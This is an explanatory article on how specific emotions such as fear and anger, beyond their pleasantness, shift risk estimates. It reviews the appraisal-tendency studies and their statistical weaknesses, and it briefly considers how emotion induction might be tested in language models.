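# How fear, anger and other specific emotions change judgment, and whether that makes a better test for emotion in AI

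## What does it mean for an emotion to affect judgment beyond being pleasant or unpleasant?

Psychologists study how feelings alter people's beliefs and choices, including those unrelated to what caused the feeling. Most early experiments compared good moods with bad ones. Few researchers asked whether two bad moods, such as fear and anger, would affect judgment in the same way.

Suppose two people are told that car accidents kill 50,000 people in the United States each year, and are then asked how many die of strokes. One is frightened because a dog has just chased her, and the other is angry because his landlord has kept his deposit. Both feel bad, and neither feeling carries any information about strokes. If only the unpleasantness mattered, both should give higher estimates than they would on an ordinary day. However, *Beyond valence* (Lerner and Keltner, 2000) reported that among 97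 students, proneness to fear went with higher estimates of this kind and proneness to anger with lower ones.

### The terms

Valence is how pleasant or unpleasant an emotion is. Relief after a good test result has positive valence, while the chased woman's fear and the tenant's anger have negative valence. Valence congruence means judgments shift in the direction of the mood. A man in a bad mood after missing his train also thinks rain is more likely and his savings are less safe. Good news shifts both judgments the other way.

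An appraisal is an evaluation of a situation, such as how certain it is or who controls it, that helps distinguish one emotion from another. A driver who blames the ice as he skids towards a ditch, with no idea what the car will do next, is frightened. He is more likely to be furious if he ends up in the same ditch but thinks another driver pushed him off the road.

Emotions also differ in whether they are caused by the thing a person is judging. Fear of flying is an integral emotion when someone is deciding whether a flight is safe, because the flight itself causes the fear. The tenant's anger is an incidental emotion when he estimates deaths from stroke, because he is angry about his deposit. Polyportis, Kokkinaki and colleagues (2020), in *Incidental Emotions and Hedonic Forecasting*, point out that incidental emotions are by definition irrelevant to the decision, which makes them useful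 to experimenters. Fear of flying might reflect something true about planes, but if anger about a deposit changes an estimate of stroke deaths, the change cannot be a sensible response to evidence about strokes.

A state emotion is momentary, like the fright after a loud bang, while a trait emotion is a person's lasting proneness to an emotion, which psychologists measure by questionnaire. Someone who reports that he gets mad easily and that other drivers infuriate him scores high on trait anger, even if he is calm when he answers. Researchers can randomly assign people to a state, using a procedure called an induction, and so test whether the emotion causes the judgment. They cannot randomly assign traits, so a link between trait anger and low risk estimates could have some third cause.

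Last, a risk estimate is a judgment of how likely an event is, such as the chance that a flight gets cancelled. A risk preference is a willingness to choose a gamble over a safer option, such as a coin toss for $100 over a certain $45. A motorcyclist may believe that crashes are common and still choose to ride. Polyportis and colleagues summarise earlier findings that angry people tend to pursue risk and fearful people tend to avoid it. Those findings describe preferences and don't by themselves show how anger or fear affects estimates.

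### The case for a single good-bad dimension

The best-known evidence for valence congruence in risk estimates comes from Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky's 1983 experiments. Participants read newspaper stories chosen to put them in a good or a bad mood, then estimated how many people die each year from various causes, such as heart attacks. Those who had read the unhappy stories gave higher estimates than those who had read the happy ones.

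Such a rise has several possible explanations, and *Affect and the Perception of Risk* (Tversky and Johnson, 1981), a short report the same pair had published two years earlier, shows how they narrowed them down. They told participants that the reading was part of a study of newspaper reporting. Each story described one person's death in graphic detail but gave almost no information about how common such deaths were. Readers were much more depressed afterwards than a control group that had read nothing. In a questionnaire that seemed unrelated, they then estimated the frequency of various causes of death, some more closely related than others to the one in the story. For the leukaemia story, stomach cancer was closely related, while tornadoes and airplane accidents were unrelated.

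The design let the researchers distinguish three effects a story might have. Readers might raise their estimate only for the cause of death in the story, treating one case as if it were a statistic. They might also raise their estimates for other causes according to how similar they were, so that a story about leukaemia would affect estimates for lung cancer but not for tornadoes. Or they might raise their estimates for every cause. In the first two studies, readers gave estimates about 40% higher than the control group's for all causes of death, whatever the story was about.

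The third study added misfortunes that kill nobody, such as bankruptcy and divorce, to the questionnaire, and these estimates rose as well. One group read a story with no death or danger in it, only a run of bad events in the main character's life. The pattern of estimates was almost identical. Tversky and Johnson concluded that a bad mood alone was enough to change the estimates, and that the size of the change did not depend on how similar the story was to the risk.

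This result favoured a single good-bad dimension. If the content of the stories had caused the effect, the leukaemia story should have affected judgments about cancers most. It did not, and the feature the stories shared was that they made people feel bad. Lerner and Keltner review two explanations psychologists already had for how feeling bad could affect such different judgments. The first is that people in a bad mood more readily recall bad things, and then use what they recall. The second, more direct explanation is that people asked a hard question consult how they feel and treat the feeling as an answer, so someone cheered up by sunshine reports being more satisfied with life as a whole. This second effect shrinks or vanishes once people trace their mood to the weather.

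However, the 1981 report compares depressed readers only with a control group that was not depressed, and not with people feeling a different unpleasant emotion. The result fits equally well with the claim that every unpleasant state raises risk estimates and the narrower claim that this particular kind of gloom does. To decide between them, researchers need to compare at least two unpleasant emotions that differ in some other respect, and they need a theory of what that respect might be.

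### How appraisals divide the unpleasant emotions

Appraisal theory offers one answer. Its central idea is that emotions come from how a person appraises an event, not from the event itself (Hofmann, Troiano and colleagues, 2020, *Appraisal Theories for Emotion Classification in Text*). The version that matters most for research on fear and anger comes from Craig Smith and Phoebe Ellsworth. In 1985, they asked people to recall times when they had felt particular emotions, from a set of fifteen, and to rate how they had seen each situation.

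Smith and Ellsworth began with eight candidate dimensions: pleasantness, anticipated effort, attention, certainty, responsibility, control, legitimacy (whether the outcome was fair) and perceived obstacle. *From Appraisal to Emotion* (Ellsworth and Smith, 1988) reports that the ratings reduced to six independent dimensions. Four matched the proposed ones, and the other two recombined responsibility and control, because participants did not separate these as finely as the theory had. One concerned whether oneself or another person was behind the situation, and the other whether a person or impersonal circumstances controlled it.

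Hofmann and colleagues reprint the original scores for some of the emotions. The scores come from a principal component analysis, which condenses many ratings into a few dimensions, so each score shows where an emotion falls relative to the others.

| Dimension | A high score means | Anger | Fear | Happiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpleasantness | the situation was unpleasant | 0.85 | 0.44 | −1.46 |
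| Responsibility | oneself, rather than someone else, was behind it | −0.94 | −0.17 | 0.09 |
| Uncertainty | it was unclear what was happening or would happen | −0.29 | 0.73 | −0.46 |
| Attention | one wanted to attend to it | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Effort | it called for exertion | 0.53 | 0.63 | −0.33 |
| Situational control | circumstances, rather than people, controlled it | −0.96 | 0.59 | −0.21 |

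Fear and anger have similar scores for attention and effort. They differ more on uncertainty, and more still on situational control, where the gap is about one and a half points. Anger scored as more unpleasant than fear, so if unpleasantness alone determined risk estimates, the angry tenant's estimate should be at least as high as the frightened woman's.

Anger's low score on the last row means that the angry person sees some human being in control, and the responsibility score suggests that this is usually somebody else. Lerner and Keltner call this dimension "individual control" and define it by whether events seem to come from individual agency or from the situation. The tenant may feel quite powerless against his landlord and still score low, because he sees the landlord as in control.

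Across all fifteen emotions, pleasantness accounted for more of the variation than any other dimension, which partly explains why a theory based on it alone had done well. But Ellsworth and Smith add that it did little to distinguish the unpleasant emotions from each other, or the pleasant ones. Once people had judged a situation to be bad, the particular emotion they felt depended most on who or what had caused it. Almost every emotion had its own combination of appraisals, although the combinations for shame and guilt were similar, as were those for anger and contempt.

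These were memories of emotions that people could name as single and pure. Someone who recalls being angry may partly report what anger is supposed to be like. Smith and Ellsworth therefore studied students before a midterm exam and again when they received their grades. Most of the students felt a mixture of emotions. Anger was still associated with unpleasantness and with another person's agency, but no longer with certainty, and fear was less strongly associated with uncertainty than the theory had predicted.

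Ellsworth and Smith then reversed the procedure. They asked 240 Stanford undergraduates to recall an unpleasant experience that fitted a given appraisal, such as one in which events were beyond anyone's control, and afterwards asked what they had felt. Appraisals of agency and situational control shifted anger, sadness and guilt as predicted, but recalling a "certain" or an "uncertain" situation did not produce the predicted differences in emotion. Correlations across the whole sample did show appraisal patterns much like those found in 1985, so the earlier findings broadly held, with weaker support for certainty than for agency.

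Hope is missing from the reprinted scores, but Polyportis and colleagues class hope and fear as uncertain emotions, and anger and happiness as certain ones. There is less evidence that hope goes with a lack of control. *CAPE* (2024), a Chinese dataset for generating emotional text with language models, leaves both hope and fear off its list of emotions for situations that a person controls. The four emotions therefore include one pleasant and one unpleasant emotion at each level of certainty and, more tentatively, of control.

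| | Certain, with people in control | Uncertain, with circumstances in control |
|---|---|---|
| **Unpleasant** | Anger | Fear |
| **Pleasant** | Happiness | Hope |

If an emotion affected judgment only through its valence (how pleasant or unpleasant it is), anger and fear should both make judgments more negative, and happiness and hope should both make them more positive. Lerner and Keltner's appraisal-tendency framework predicts an emotion's effect on judgment from its appraisals as well as its valence. Anger could then resemble happiness on some judgments because the two share an appraisal, which valence alone would not predict.

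The emotions do not fit the square exactly. Happiness leans only slightly towards human control. Certainty and control are separate dimensions that happen to line up for these four emotions. They do not line up for sadness, which scores zero on uncertainty but 1.15 on situational control, well above fear. Fear and anger differ on both dimensions, so a difference in their effects on judgment cannot by itself show which appraisal is responsible.

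### Why the question arises for artificial systems

Researchers now try to induce emotions in language models. A model that has just processed a gloomy passage may well give gloomier answers, but this can easily happen without anything like an emotion, because gloomy words make further gloomy words more probable. That is why there is interest in a more demanding pattern, in which inducing two different unpleasant emotions shifts the same risk estimate in opposite directions. Interpreting such a pattern requires distinguishing functional affect from felt emotion. Functional affect is an internal state that plays the causal role of an emotion, whether or not anything is felt. In the case of fear, it is a state that a threat sets off, that outlasts the threat and that tilts later, unrelated judgments towards danger. Felt emotion is the experience itself, such as what it is like to be afraid.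 A system could have functional affect without feeling anything, or have neither and still describe emotions well. *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025) put Smith and Ellsworth's fifteen emotions and seventeen appraisal questions to language models. A model that answers such questions as people do has reproduced how people describe fear. To find out whether a fear-like state changes the model's other judgments, researchers need to try to induce that state and then give the model an unrelated task.

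## Why would fear and anger push risk estimates in opposite directions?

Lerner and Keltner used one body of theory to explain why the tenant's anger should affect his estimate of stroke deaths at all, and another to explain why it should lower the estimate.

### How an emotion reaches an unrelated judgment

To explain the carry-over, Lerner and Keltner drew on theories that treat emotions as ways of dealing with problems. In these theories, an emotion coordinates a person's body, attention and memory so that she can respond quickly to a threat or an opportunity. Fear of a dog, for example, interrupts whatever a woman was thinking about and makes her scan the street for other dangers. Lerner and Keltner suggest that this shift in attention can be strong enough to affect her thoughts about unrelated events, and that it lasts until she has dealt with whatever set off the emotion.

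Appraisal theory then predicts what form the carry-over takes. A frightened person is unsure what will happen next and feels that circumstances, rather than people, are in control. Lerner and Keltner propose that she will tend to see new situations the same way, which they call an appraisal tendency. When the dog appears, the woman judges that it might do anything and that nobody is in charge of it, and she becomes frightened. She is then inclined to see other things as unpredictable and beyond anyone's control. When a questionnaire asks her about strokes, she thinks of them as something that can happen to anybody at any time, and gives a high number.

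The later steps can happen without the first one. In 1993, Keltner, Ellsworth and Edwards got participants to move their facial muscles into an angry or a sad expression without telling them what the expression was. Nothing had happened to make them angry or sad, yet their later judgments about the causes of events shifted as the emotion's appraisals would suggest. Han, Lerner and Keltner (2007) conclude in *Feelings and Consumer Decision Making* that appraisals need not cause an emotion, as long as they accompany it. Appraisals and emotions can also reinforce each other. Blaming his landlord makes the tenant angrier, and his anger then makes him blame the landlord more.

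Lerner and Keltner expect trait emotions to affect judgment in the same direction as momentary ones, because people prone to fear feel it more often and more strongly. They make no claim about which has the larger effect. A momentary fright is usually more intense, but people can trace it to its cause more easily and so discount it.

### From appraisals to a number

To predict whether an emotion would raise or lower risk estimates, Lerner and Keltner also needed evidence that certainty and control affect how risky things seem. They found it in earlier work by Paul Slovic and other psychologists on how people judge hazards. Those judgments varied along two broad factors, which Slovic called "unknown risk" and "dread risk". Unknown risk is high for hazards that people regard as uncertain, and dread risk is high for hazards that people feel they can't individually control.

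Fear makes people more likely to see uncertainty and a lack of control, so hazards should seem both more unknown and more dreadful, and risk estimates should rise. Anger should lower estimates because it inclines people to see events as predictable and under human control. The tenant might think strokes have known causes that people can do something about. By the same reasoning, happiness should lower estimates, since it also comes with a sense of certainty and control. Surprise, which Lerner and Keltner class as pleasant but uncertain, should raise them, which valence congruence could not predict.

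The argument is stronger for control than for certainty. Lerner and Keltner define certainty as how predictable and comprehensible future events seem, but predictable events can still be bad. A villager who is sure that the river will flood this week, for example, rates the risk as very high. Certainty should lower an estimate only if people are certain that things will go well, or if they find predictability reassuring in itself.

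Some evidence suggests that angry people are not certain that things will go well. *Portrait of The Angry Decision Maker* (Lerner and Tiedens, 2006) describes experiments by David DeSteno and colleagues in which angry participants thought infuriating events, such as a dealer knowingly selling them a bad car, were more likely than sad participants did. Lerner and Tiedens propose that angry people are optimistic about themselves, so they expect trouble but also expect to overcome it. That could explain why an angry man thinks he is unlikely to have a heart attack. It less clearly explains the result from 2000, because those students were estimating how many Americans die of strokes and floods, not their own risk.

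The prediction also depends on how ambiguous the event is. *Associations of fear, anger, happiness, and hope with risk judgments*, a registered replication of Lerner and Keltner's later work, separates ambiguous events from unambiguous ones. Roughly, an ambiguous event leaves people room to decide for themselves how certain and controllable it is. For these events, it lists the hypothesis that hope, like fear, goes with less optimism. Unambiguous events leave little room for an appraisal tendency to affect how someone interprets them, so valence should determine the direction. Anger should then go with less optimism, like fear, and hope with more, like happiness.

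### Whose control?

The meaning of "control" shifts during the argument, from other people's control over events to the angry person's own. Ellsworth and Smith tie anger to another person's agency, and in Lerner and Keltner's table of predictions, angry people likewise see bad events as under human control and as other people's doing. Later in the same paper, Lerner and Keltner predict that anger should strengthen the illusion of control, people's tendency to overestimate their own influence over outcomes, because anger involves attributions of "personal control".

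Lerner and Tiedens combine the two by proposing that an angry person holds someone else responsible for the offence but believes he can still influence the situation. These beliefs are compatible because responsibility for what has happened is different from power over what happens next. Ellsworth and Smith give the example of a driver who forgets to set the brakes on a San Francisco hill and is responsible for a situation she can no longer control. However, the 1985 ratings do not establish that angry people feel in control themselves.

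The predictions depend on the reading. Suppose we ask the tenant how likely he is to fall off his bicycle this year, and how likely someone is to burgle his flat. If anger makes him feel in charge of what happens to him, his bicycle estimate should fall, and perhaps the burglary estimate too, since he can buy a better lock. If it makes him see other people as in control, there is little reason for his bicycle estimate to change, and he may well think burglary more likely. If it only makes him see human agency where he would otherwise have seen chance, it is hard to predict either estimate. Dread risk concerns the individual's own control over a hazard, so the step from anger to low estimates works best on the first reading, which Smith and Ellsworth's ratings support least.

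Other researchers have used the second reading. Lerner and Tiedens report an experiment by Dunn and Schweitzer in which angry people trusted their co-workers less, and a sense that other people were in control accounted for the effect. Rachev, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Replicating the Disease framing problem during the 2020 COVID-19 pandemic*, likewise describe anger as involving "high other-person control". They measured trust but not anger in their survey of 88,181 people in 47 countries. They reasoned that distrust involves the same appraisal as anger and should therefore go with riskier choices, but they found no relation between trust in the government's handling of the virus and risk aversion. This is only weak evidence against the framework, because someone can distrust a government without being angry.

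### Which judgments change, and when the effect ends

Han and colleagues limit the framework with what they call the matching constraint. An emotion should affect a judgment only if the judgment depends on one of that emotion's central appraisals. Fear should therefore affect estimates of risk but not judgments of fairness, which they say do not depend on certainty or control. If frightened people rated everything worse, including the fairness of a court ruling, the constraint would have failed, and valence, or a general bad mood, would be the simpler explanation.

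The original framework dealt only with the content of people's thoughts. Lerner and Tiedens extended it to depth, meaning how carefully people think. People who already feel certain should see less need to examine the evidence. In one study by Tiedens and Linton, participants wrote about past events that had made them either angry or worried, then filled in an opinion survey that seemed unrelated. The angry participants relied more on whether a claim came from an expert and less on the quality of the argument. On this account, anger and happiness should make people think less carefully, while fear and hope should make them think more carefully.

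Risk estimates are harder to interpret when people differ in how deeply they think. An angry person might give a low number because he feels in control, or because he wrote down the first figure that came to mind. Small and Lerner found one way to separate such explanations. Sad participants recommended more generous welfare payments than angry ones did, but the difference disappeared when participants had to do another mental task at the same time. Han and colleagues infer that the two groups had differed in how deeply they thought. A similar test could show whether frightened and angry people's risk estimates still differ when neither group can think hard.

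Han and colleagues describe two conditions, besides the emotion fading, that should end the carry-over. One is that the person's problem gets solved. Goldberg, Lerner and Tetlock made participants angry about a crime and then asked them to judge unrelated negligence cases. Participants judged the defendants more harshly only if the criminal had escaped punishment on a technicality. Lerner and Keltner reject the explanation that participants were harsher because harsher penalties make sense in a world where criminals go free. In interviews afterwards, participants firmly believed that the first case had not influenced them.

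Under this condition, the tenant's anger should stop affecting his estimate of stroke deaths once the landlord returns the deposit, even if he is still angry. But if the effect came from the unpleasantness of his mood, it should last as long as he feels bad.

The other condition is that people become aware of how they are making the judgment. When Lerner, Goldberg and Tetlock told participants they would have to account for their decisions, anger about an earlier event no longer predicted how much they punished defendants. But Han and colleagues think people usually fail to correct for their emotions, because many problems never get solved and people seldom have a reason to monitor their own thinking. Even a warning may not help. In one of their studies, disgusted participants got rid of their possessions although the researchers had told them not to.

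It is unclear how long the carry-over lasts, because almost all the studies measured judgment at one point in time. *Appraising the Appraisal-Tendency Framework* (Cavanaugh, Bettman and colleagues, 2007), a commentary on Han and colleagues' article, proposes studying sequences of decisions. For example, a shopper's emotional reaction to finding that a shop has run out of what she wanted could affect what she chooses later.

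### A toy model

A small invented example makes it easier to see what the framework commits its supporters to. Suppose someone in no particular emotional state puts the chance that an airline cancels her flight at 30%. An unpleasant emotion adds 2 points and a pleasant one subtracts 2. A sense of uncertainty and low control adds 5 points, and a sense of certainty and control subtracts 5. In symbols,

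estimate = 30 + v × U + a × L

where v is the weight on valence, here 2, and a is the weight on appraisal, here 5. U is +1 for unpleasant emotions and −1 for pleasant ones. L is +1 when certainty and control are low and −1 when they are high. The table also shows what happens with a smaller appraisal weight, and with none.

| Emotion | U | L | Estimate if v = 2, a = 5 | Estimate if v = 2, a = 1 | Estimate if v = 2, a = 0 |
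|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear | +1 | +1 | 37% | 33% | 32% |
| Anger | +1 | −1 | 27% | 31% | 32% |
| Happiness | −1 | −1 | 23% | 27% | 28% |
| Hope | −1 | +1 | 33% | 29% | 28% |
| None | 0 | 0 | 30% | 30% | 30% |

If appraisals have no weight, only valence matters, so fear and anger lead to the same risk estimate, as do happiness and hope. The replication's hypotheses include the same pattern for unambiguous events.

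The other two columns show that fear and anger can have different effects without moving estimates in opposite directions from neutral, though people often treat these as the same claim. In the model, the gap between the fear and anger estimates is always twice the appraisal weight, a, so they differ whenever a is above zero. But anger changes the neutral estimate by v − a, so it lowers the estimate only if a exceeds the valence weight, v. When a is 5, anger lowers the estimate by 3 points. When a is 1, fear and anger still differ, but both raise the estimate.

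The model gives fear and anger the same unpleasantness, although anger scored as more unpleasant in the 1985 ratings. If anger's unpleasantness added 4 points instead of 2, the estimate with the larger appraisal weight would be 29%, barely below neutral. The model also combines certainty and control into one term and adds the effects together. Han and colleagues acknowledge that research had mostly tested additive effects, and that appraisals might instead multiply or cancel each other.

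### "Different" is not "opposite"

Lerner and Keltner's second paper, *Fear, anger, and risk* (2001), claims that fear and anger have "opposite effects" on perceived risk. The abstract of *Effects of Fear and Anger on Perceived Risks of Terrorism*, a study of 973 Americans after the attacks of September 11, 2001, says that fear raised risk estimates and anger lowered them. But when Lerner and Tiedens summarise the effects of induced anger in these two studies, they describe angry people as optimistic relative to fearful people. Comparing those two groups measures the difference between them but cannot show whether anger lowered anyone's estimate.

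Lerner and Tiedens argue that anger also produces optimism "in an absolute sense", because angry people were about as optimistic as happy ones. This argument is reasonable in the toy model, because anger's risk estimate is below neutral exactly when it is closer to happiness's estimate than to fear's. Both are true when the appraisal weight exceeds the valence weight.

But this holds only because the model puts neutral people halfway between the extremes. Suppose the fearful, angry and happy groups still give 37%, 27% and 23%, but neutral people would have said 25%. The angry group's estimate is still much closer to the happy group's than to the fearful group's. Yet both unpleasant emotions would have made people more pessimistic, with fear raising the estimate by 12 points and anger by 2, while happiness lowered it by 2. To rule this out, researchers need a control group in which they induce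 no emotion.

Studies of trait emotion don't have this problem in the same form, because they compare angrier people with less angry ones. In Lerner and Keltner's sample from 2000, people prone to anger also tended to be prone to fear, so the analysis estimated how each emotion was related to risk estimates while holding the other constant. If angrier people give lower estimates than equally fearful people who are less angry, then anger and fear really are linked to risk estimates in opposite directions, though the link need not be causal.

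Two of the risk-perception studies that Lerner and Tiedens list compared induced anger with a neutral state. Hemenover and Zhang found that angry participants played down the importance of two misfortunes they had imagined happening to them, but this is not an estimate of how likely something is. Fischhoff and colleagues found that angry participants judged the risks of terrorism to be lower than both fearful and neutral participants did. However, the researchers had induced emotions about the September 11 attacks themselves, so the anger was integral to the judgment, not incidental.

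## What did the original fear and anger studies find?

The early evidence for the appraisal-tendency framework comes from six studies in three papers that Jennifer Lerner and her colleagues published between 2000 and 2003. Most of the studies measured how prone people were to fear and anger. Only two induced the emotions, and neither had a neutral control group.

| Study | Fear and anger | What participants judged | Neutral group |
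|---|---|---|---|
| Lerner and Keltner, 2000 | Measured as traits | Yearly US deaths from 12 causes | Not applicable |
| *Fear, anger, and risk*, Study 1 | Measured as traits | A certain outcome or a gamble | Not applicable |
| Study 2 | Measured as traits, along with happiness | Chances of good and bad events in their own lives | Not applicable |
| Study 3 | Measured as traits | Ambiguous and unambiguous events | Not applicable |
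| Study 4 | Induced | Chances of life events | None |
| *Effects of Fear and Anger on Perceived Risks of Terrorism*, 2003 | Measured, then induced | Chances of terrorism and of routine misfortunes | None |

### Fearful and angry students

In the first study, Lerner and Keltner gave 97 undergraduates, 28 men and 69 women, several packets of questionnaires that supposedly came from different researchers. The first packet measured their emotions. A later one asked them to estimate how many Americans die each year from causes such as brain cancer and floods. These were estimates of ordinary yearly death tolls, although the paper describes them as judgments of "future events".

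The researchers measured fear with a list of twelve frightening things, such as snakes and enclosed places, combined with a standard questionnaire about how often people feel nervous or anxious. The fear score is therefore partly a measure of anxiety. For anger, they combined a standard scale with ten statements they had written themselves, including "I often blame others before blaming myself". But blaming others is one of the appraisals that the framework uses to explain anger's effects, so a student who habitually blames others could score as slightly angrier for that reason alone.

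The students' guesses about deaths spread over several orders of magnitude, so the researchers took logarithms to keep a few enormous guesses from dominating the result. They then combined the twelve answers into one score and estimated its relationship to each emotion, holding the other constant. Fear was associated with higher risk estimates (t = 2.39) and anger with lower ones (t = −2.00). A t value is an estimate divided by its standard error, which measures how much the estimate would vary from sample to sample. With 97 people, a t value beyond about ±1.99 is statistically significant, so the anger result was barely significant. The corresponding correlations are modest, about 0.24 for fear and −0.20 for anger.

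The anger result also depends on holding fear constant. The correlation between the two traits was 0.48. Together with the t values, this implies that the simple correlations with risk estimates were only about 0.16 for fear and −0.10 for anger, and neither would be significant in a sample of this size. Holding fear constant is still the right way to measure what anger adds. But a student's anger alone would have predicted very little about her estimates, because angrier students also tended to be more fearful, and fear was associated with higher estimates.

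It is also unclear whether the anger-prone students were angry when they made their estimates. Lerner and Keltner checked this by comparing students with very high and very low trait scores. At the start of the session, fear-prone students felt much more fear than those with low fear scores. Anger-prone students felt only slightly more anger than those with low anger scores, and the reported p value of .09 is one-tailed, which means it counts only differences in the predicted direction. The two-tailed value would be about .18. So the low estimates may have come from a lasting habit of seeing the world as controllable rather than from anger felt at the time.

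Lerner and Keltner also consider whether fearful people have lived through more danger than angry people and so have better reason to expect it. They cite earlier research showing that anger-prone people lead riskier lives. This makes the explanation less plausible in its simple form, but taking risks could also lead people to expect less danger. Someone who has driven too fast for ten years without an accident may conclude that accidents are rare.

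Even so, valence congruence predicted that trait anger would go with higher estimates, but it tended to go with lower ones. The study therefore supports "opposite", but only as a description of how lasting traits are linked to estimates.

### A choice between certainty and a gamble

In Study 1 of the second paper, *Fear, anger, and risk*, participants made a choice instead of an estimate. They were given the "Asian disease" problem, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman devised in 1981. Participants imagine that the United States is preparing for a disease that will kill 600 people if nobody acts, and they choose between two programmes. One will save 200 people for certain. The other will also save 200 on average, but it has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody.

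Another version describes the same outcomes as deaths. Under one programme, 400 people will die for certain. Under the other, there is a one-third chance that nobody will die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 will. In Tversky and Kahneman's original study, 72% of participants chose the certain programme in the lives-saved version, but 78% chose the gamble in the deaths version.

Lerner and Keltner used the problem to compare people with different levels of trait fear and trait anger. Fearful people tended to choose the certain programme, and angry people the gamble. The framework can explain this difference because the programmes save the same number of people on average but differ in how certain the outcome is. Someone who already feels that too much is uncertain has a reason to prefer a guaranteed 200 survivors. The difference would be hard to explain if both emotions simply made people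 gloomier.

However, this is evidence about risk preferences and only weak evidence about risk estimates, because the problem states every probability. An angry person might have a distorted sense of risk, choosing the gamble because she feels lucky and treats the one-third chance as if it were higher. But she might also accept that the chance is one-third and choose the gamble because she finds it intolerable to give up on 400 people.

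### Optimism about one's own life

Study 2 again asked for estimates, this time of how likely good and bad events were in the participants' own lives. Someone who thought she was likely to enjoy her job and unlikely to have a heart attack would count as optimistic. The 2000 study asked only about deaths, so a student who carelessly wrote low numbers would have looked optimistic. In Study 2, the same habit would make her look optimistic about heart attacks but pessimistic about her job, so carelessness alone should not produce optimism overall.

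The researchers also measured happiness. Fearful people were pessimistic, and angry people's estimates were closer to those of happy people than to those of fearful people, contrary to valence congruence. This is stronger evidence against a single good-bad dimension than a difference between fear and anger alone, which could be explained by fear feeling worse than anger. It is much harder to explain with valence why anger, an unpleasant emotion, had effects more like those of happiness than those of fear.

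These estimates were also about people's own lives, so a feeling of personal control could explain them more easily than it could explain the 2000 study's estimates of national death tolls.

### Ambiguous events

Study 3 compared events that were ambiguous in certainty and control with events that were not. Suppose a woman has to estimate her chance of losing her job. If she focuses on her own performance, she may feel in control, but if she focuses on the economy, she may not. An emotion could influence which view she takes. She has much less room for interpretation when she estimates her chance of being caught in an earthquake, because nobody controls earthquakes.

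As the framework predicts, the difference between fearful and angry people's estimates depended on how ambiguous the events were. The relation between emotion and estimates changed with the events' certainty and control (in statistical terms, these features moderated the effect).

How much this supports the framework depends on how people judge unambiguous events. If the difference between fear and anger only becomes smaller, that may be because people agree more closely about such events, which leaves less room for any influence, whether an appraisal, a mood or a careless guess. The framework gets more distinctive support if anger goes with optimism about ambiguous events and pessimism about unambiguous ones, because a general loss of sensitivity would not turn optimism into pessimism.

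Any such comparison is also limited because the researchers used different events rather than more and less ambiguous versions of the same event. Different events can also differ in severity, familiarity and how often people think about them.

### Inducing the emotions

In Study 4, the researchers induced fear or anger instead of measuring traits. The angry group then made more optimistic estimates than the fearful group. Hot-tempered people having led different lives can't explain this result, because random assignment should make such people about equally common in both groups.

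The researchers also used a mediation analysis to test whether the participants' appraisals accounted for the difference. If control explains the difference, the angry group should report a stronger sense of control than the fearful group, and people who report more control should give more optimistic estimates. The difference in estimates should also shrink when the analysis compares angry and fearful people who report equal control. The analysis treats this reduction as the part of the difference that control explains.

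This test in Study 4 supported control but not certainty as the route from emotion to estimate, although the framework predicts the effects of fear and anger from both appraisals. The evidence for control is also weaker than the evidence that the emotions changed people's estimates, because the researchers assigned the emotions but only measured how much control people felt. People who expect their lives to go well may report more control for that reason, which would produce the same statistical pattern.

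Study 4 had no neutral group, so it shows that induced fear and induced anger affect risk estimates differently, but not that they have opposite effects. The paper's claim of "opposite effects" relies on the trait studies for the direction of the link between anger and risk estimates, and on Study 4 for causation. No single study in the paper shows that making people angry lowers their risk estimates.

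### What critics found in the 2001 paper

Later critics objected to the use of extreme groups, in which researchers study only people with very high or very low scores on an emotion scale. The method makes differences easier to detect, but it also makes a relation look stronger than it is in the population. If trait anger and risk estimates had a correlation of −0.20 among everyone, a researcher who kept only the angriest and calmest quarters would find about −0.27. The direction would be correct, but anyone who used that figure to plan a later study would expect too strong a relation.

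The critics also pointed to one-tailed tests with p values of .055 and .08. A p value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no real effect. Researchers usually count differences in both directions, which would double these values to .11 and .16. A one-tailed test is defensible when a theory predicts the direction in advance, as the framework does, but even the one-tailed values miss the usual threshold of .05. These results are weak evidence on their own, so the case depends on the other studies finding effects in the same direction.

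### A national experiment after September 11

After the terrorist attacks of September 11, 2001, the researchers tested the idea on a much larger and more varied sample. The third paper, *Effects of Fear and Anger on Perceived Risks of Terrorism*, studied 973 Americans aged 13 to 88, chosen to represent the country. According to Carnegie Mellon's *Study Reveals Impact of Fear, Anger on American Perceptions of Terrorism*, the researchers reached people at home through Web TVs, devices that connected a television to the internet. They first asked about people's reactions nine days after the attacks. Eight weeks later, they surveyed the same people again, this time inducing emotions.

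ScienceNOW's *Emotions Sway View of Terrorism Risk* (2003) says the researchers induced emotion with a writing task, followed by news reports and images. Schneier's *Security Perception* (2008) quotes one of the researchers as saying they ran pilot tests to find coverage of the attacks that caused mainly fear or mainly anger. One frightening report was about bioterrorism, and an infuriating one showed people celebrating the attacks. Carnegie Mellon describes only these two conditions, but Medical News Today (2005) says the researchers also induced sadness.

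Participants then estimated the chances of various events over the next twelve months. *Judged Terror Risk and Proximity to the World Trade Center* (Fischhoff, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2003) lists five events related to terrorism, such as being injured in an attack, and three routine risks, such as being a victim of other violent crime. People in the fear condition saw more risk from terrorism to themselves, the average American and the country than people in the anger condition did. They also planned more precautions.

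Both groups' estimates were far too high. On average, people put their own chance of being hurt by terrorism in the coming year at about 20%. If that average had been right, terrorists would have hurt more than 50 million Americans within a year. So "optimistic" here means less pessimistic, and the angry group's lower estimates were closer to the truth. But Baruch Fischhoff, one of the researchers, did not conclude that anger improves judgment. In Medical News Today, he warns that angry people may exaggerate the chance that anti-terrorism programmes will succeed.

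### What the clips could have changed

In the national experiment, unlike the questionnaire studies of students' temperaments, the clips could have changed people's beliefs as well as their emotions. A report about bioterrorism may remind viewers of a danger they had forgotten, and they could reasonably raise their estimate of the risk of terrorism after seeing it. Viewers who see coverage of people celebrating the attacks learn mainly who approves of them. The two groups might therefore have given different estimates even if nobody had felt anything. Tversky and Johnson had partly avoided this problem by choosing stories with almost no information about how common the deaths were.

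Lerner and Tiedens report that inducing anger about the attacks also changed judgments of routine risks, such as getting the flu. This is the most useful result in the paper for separating the effect of an emotion from the effect of new information, because a report about bioterrorism gives no obvious reason to worry more about ordinary crime. It is also closer to the carry-over the framework describes, since the emotion came from something other than the risk being judged.

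Like Study 4, the experiment had no neutral group, so it can only show that fear and anger had different effects. A sadness group cannot serve as a neutral group, because sadness is also unpleasant and may affect estimates in its own way. The larger sample does make the difference between the fear and anger groups more credible.

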